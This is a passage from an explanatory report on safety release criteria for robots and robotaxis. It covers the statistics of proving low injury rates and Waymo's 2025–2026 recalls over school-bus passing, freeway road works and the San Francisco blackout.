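| Waymo's criteria | Following road rules, avoiding collisions | Mileage caps, gradual release, power to suspend service | High-severity assessment, with unpublished targets |
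| California | Test miles at each stage | Controlled stops after a system failure, orders to leave emergency areas within two minutes | Safety case, with no required failure rate |
| China's humanoid standards | Grasping, walking, lifting, processing information | Speed near people | None among the reported thresholds |
| ISO tests for walking robots | Stairs, slopes and obstacles | None reported | None reported |
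| EU Machinery Regulation | Not its main purpose | Safety requirements for design and construction | Risk assessment, with no required failure rate |

Most numerical release criteria measure capability, because a team can count successful grasps in an afternoon but could need years to measure the rate of failures that cause serious injury. Limits on harm, such as caps on speed and force, are often the most dependable protection because they make a robot less dangerous even when it fails in a way nobody predicted. They also restrict what the robot can do, so companies will be under pressure to relax them.

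### A 90% threshold and a one-in-a-million injury

A robot that completes 29 grasps without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. If nobody was hurt, the same 29 grasps show only that it injures someone in at most about 10% of grasps. By the 3/n rule, it would take 3 million grasps without an injury to show that the robot injures someone at most once in a million grasps.

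The success rate isn't a substitute for the injury rate, because the share of failures that hurt someone varies between robots. A robot that drops a light parcel behind a barrier is less likely to hurt someone than one that drops a heavy box beside people.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping success rate | 90% | 99.9% |
| Failed grasps per million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures that injure someone | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
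| Injuries per million grasps | 1 | 10 |

Robot B is far better at grasping but injures ten times as many people. A grasping test would also count it as a success if a robot picked up a knife cleanly and then injured a worker as it swung round.

If 1,000 robots each make 2,000 grasps a day, an injury rate of one in a million grasps means about two injuries a day. Raising the threshold to 99.99% wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot could demonstrate that rate with 30,000 clean grasps. Showing that injuries are rarer than one in a million grasps would take 100 times as many.

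A standard could require evidence that is more practical to collect by setting a separate limit on near misses, such as a heavy box landing where a person could have been standing. If these happen 50 times as often as injuries, a manufacturer would need about 60,000 grasps without a near miss instead of 3 million without an injury. But the manufacturer would also have to show that no more than one near miss in 50 leads to an injury, and that injuries happen only after such a near miss.

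## Robotaxi repairs after release: school buses and road works

Some faults appear only after a robot has met its release criteria and entered public use. Such faults and their repairs are unusually well documented for Waymo's robotaxis, because the company must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and explain how it corrected them. These corrections legally count as recalls, although Waymo owns the cars and usually only updates their software.

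In 2025 and 2026 Waymo repaired software that had let its cars pass stopped school buses and drive into closed freeway lanes. Incidents of both kinds continued after the repairs.

### A fault that arrived with an update

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged that similar incidents had probably happened already.

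Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which manufacturers fill in themselves. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

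A regression test that simulated a bus remaining stopped with its lights flashing might have exposed the fault, but only if the scene also triggered the mistaken prediction.

In October Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company installed a repair between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined because it believed its recent repairs were sufficient. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

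Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, had called the September incident an "edge case". That seems wrong if it means the situation is rare, since school buses stop on ordinary streets every school day.

### Incidents after the repair

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair. It reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

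Opening a recall query does not mean NHTSA has found that a repair failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential and has not established what caused the later ones.

Without the total or the dates, "most" could mean very different things. The fault was widespread for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the repair and the opening of the query. If Waymo had driven the same distance each week and the repair had no effect, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. If the repair had cut weekly incidents by 70%, slightly more than half would still have come after it. But if NHTSA counted incidents only up to the end of January, about eight school weeks after the repair,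 a majority would mean that incidents had become more frequent.

A before-and-after comparison also requires the same reporting effort in both periods. Austin's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, while a district without them may rely on bus drivers' written reports. People also report more once they know a regulator is interested. In this invented example, a repair halves the true rate of illegal passes while the fleet and reporting both grow.

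| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped buses that the cars met | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Illegal passes | 20 | 40 |
| True rate per 1,000 buses | 2 | 1 |
| Share of passes that people reported | 25% | 75% |
| Reported passes | 5 | 30 |
| Reported rate per 1,000 buses | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Reported passes rise sixfold, and even the reported rate per bus goes up by half.

In reply to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The 12 citations in the recall report came over about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received around 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so chance is unlikely to explain the absence of citations.

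But the number of citations depends on enforcement as well as driving. The first incident that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, produced no citation, and if officials became less inclined to issue them, the cars could have kept passing stopped buses without adding to the count. Waymo's reply suggests that citations continued until about March, about four months after it reported the repair complete. The company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed.

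### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At least one later incident had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

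The November repair may have worked in this case, since the car waited until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Passing a stopped school bus therefore has at least two causes, software errors and mistakes by remote assistants, and the software repair addresses only the first. Waymo could address the second by training its assistants better, or by requiring more than one answer before a car ignores flashing lights it has detected. The National Transportation Safety Board's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong or how many other incidents involved remote staff.

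Five other vehicles, presumably driven by people, passed the same bus.

### Road works in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, named construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways. Six Waymo cars had already got stuck on a coned-off ramp in San Francisco in April 2024, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The company had therefore foreseen that road works could be a hazard.

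In the 2026 sequence below, the entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo also wrote, and the autumn counts come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned road works | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
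| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | None listed | Waymo updated all 3,871 affected vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Freeway driving continued |
| 9 November | Three more | California banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November |

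The first repair dealt mostly with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance. In the Bay Area, the software had either failed to recognise the road works or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily fix either fault.

The June update addressed both. It also made cars slow down when they detected possible road works, and Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to help. But a car that doesn't recognise road works won't slow down, and remote help may come too late. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins of the Verge explains that communication delays are a serious problem at 70 miles per hour. At that speed a car covers more than 60 metres in two seconds.

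It is hard to tell how much the June repair helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring, and there were 11 over 40 days in the autumn. These similar counts don't account for how far the cars drove on freeways in each period, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The incidents also came in clusters, with all 13 spring incidents falling on three days, probably because several cars met the same closure and made the same mistake. That leaves too few independent failures in each period to measure a change in the rate, but enough to show that the problem hadn't gone away.

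### California's freeway ban

Two incidents led to the ban. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered road works on US 101 on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department noted the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

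Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo had finished the intersection update on 6 November. Hawkins suggested on 23 November that software for the freeway problems had already gone out, but Waymo had said on 20 November that it was still working on the closed-lane repair.

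As of 30 November, Waymo still had not finished a repair, and there were no reports that California had lifted the ban. Keeping the cars off freeways is the only remedy so far that clearly prevents these incidents. It shrinks the operational design domain, so it works regardless of what is wrong with the software.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can detect and respond to road works and emergency vehicles. It is still testing on freeways, but with specialists behind the wheel, a return to a more protected stage. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closed lanes without a wrongful entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter no more than one closed lane in 1,000.

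### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some blocking traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

A few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff couldn't keep up.

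This was a common-cause failure, because one event affected many cars that relied on the same team. Suppose 40 assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 120 requests a minute, so if cars usually send five a minute, few cars wait. If 600 cars send requests within the same minute, the last one waits about five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. A test with one car, or with 600 cars at different times, would not show this delay.

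In such an event, a high average success rate can also mask many failures. If the cars had failed at one crossing in 50, their success rate would have been 98%, but they would still have caused about 140 obstructions in one day.

Waymo responded by planning updates to tell its cars about power cuts, so that they could proceed with less hesitation. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks from junctions where the lights aren't working. In Austin, the human check caused the failure. Waymo needs to know how often its assistants answer wrongly, how long they take when busy, and how well the cars drive without them to decide when a car should ask and when it should proceed.

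### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo sets these incidents against its overall crash record. In November 2025 it claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's figure of "twelve times fewer" injury crashes involving pedestrians, which is equivalent to the 92% reduction. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

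*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four metropolitan areas with human crash rates in the same areas. They adjusted for where in each city the cars drove, and for injury crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The human rates covered only surface streets, not freeways, so the study can't show how Waymo compares with human drivers on the roads from which California has banned it.

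Outside evidence is consistent with this but more limited. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers, although Waymo employees co-wrote the study. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) mentions the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The newspaper's analysis is independent, but it does not compare Waymo with human drivers.

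Even a good comparison with human driving can leave out part of what people want to know about a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. NHTSA (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries, and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14.

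If that is right, the car's braking probably spared the child a worse injury, since an impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6. But the comparison assumes both drivers start in the same situation, and a careful driver who saw the children and the double-parked cars might already have been going slower than 17. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

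### A persistent fault in a safer fleet

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the freeway closed-lane incidents, so neither added to its crash rate in the comparison, however close a car came to a child or a road worker.

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles a year, about two million a week, and has two serious-injury crashes, 90% fewer than the 20 that human drivers would have over that distance. Suppose the robotaxis also pass 100 stopped school buses a year, with a one in 500 chance each time of seriously injuring a child. That adds an expected 0.2 serious crashes a year, and the overall reduction falls from 90% to 89%. In most years no child would be hurt, and nobody could tell from the crash totals whether a repair had worked, so engineers would have to count how often the cars pass stopped buses.

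If Waymo's figures are roughly right, the comparison with human drivers is therefore a good reason not to take the whole fleet off the road over the school-bus fault. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a narrow restriction, such as the one Austin's school district asked for, because Waymo could keep most of the benefit while it repaired the fault.

Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise travel with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. Five apparently did so in Austin on 12 January. Assessing that argument would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass a stopped bus. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the human rate before deciding on the December recall, but the recall report gives neither rate.
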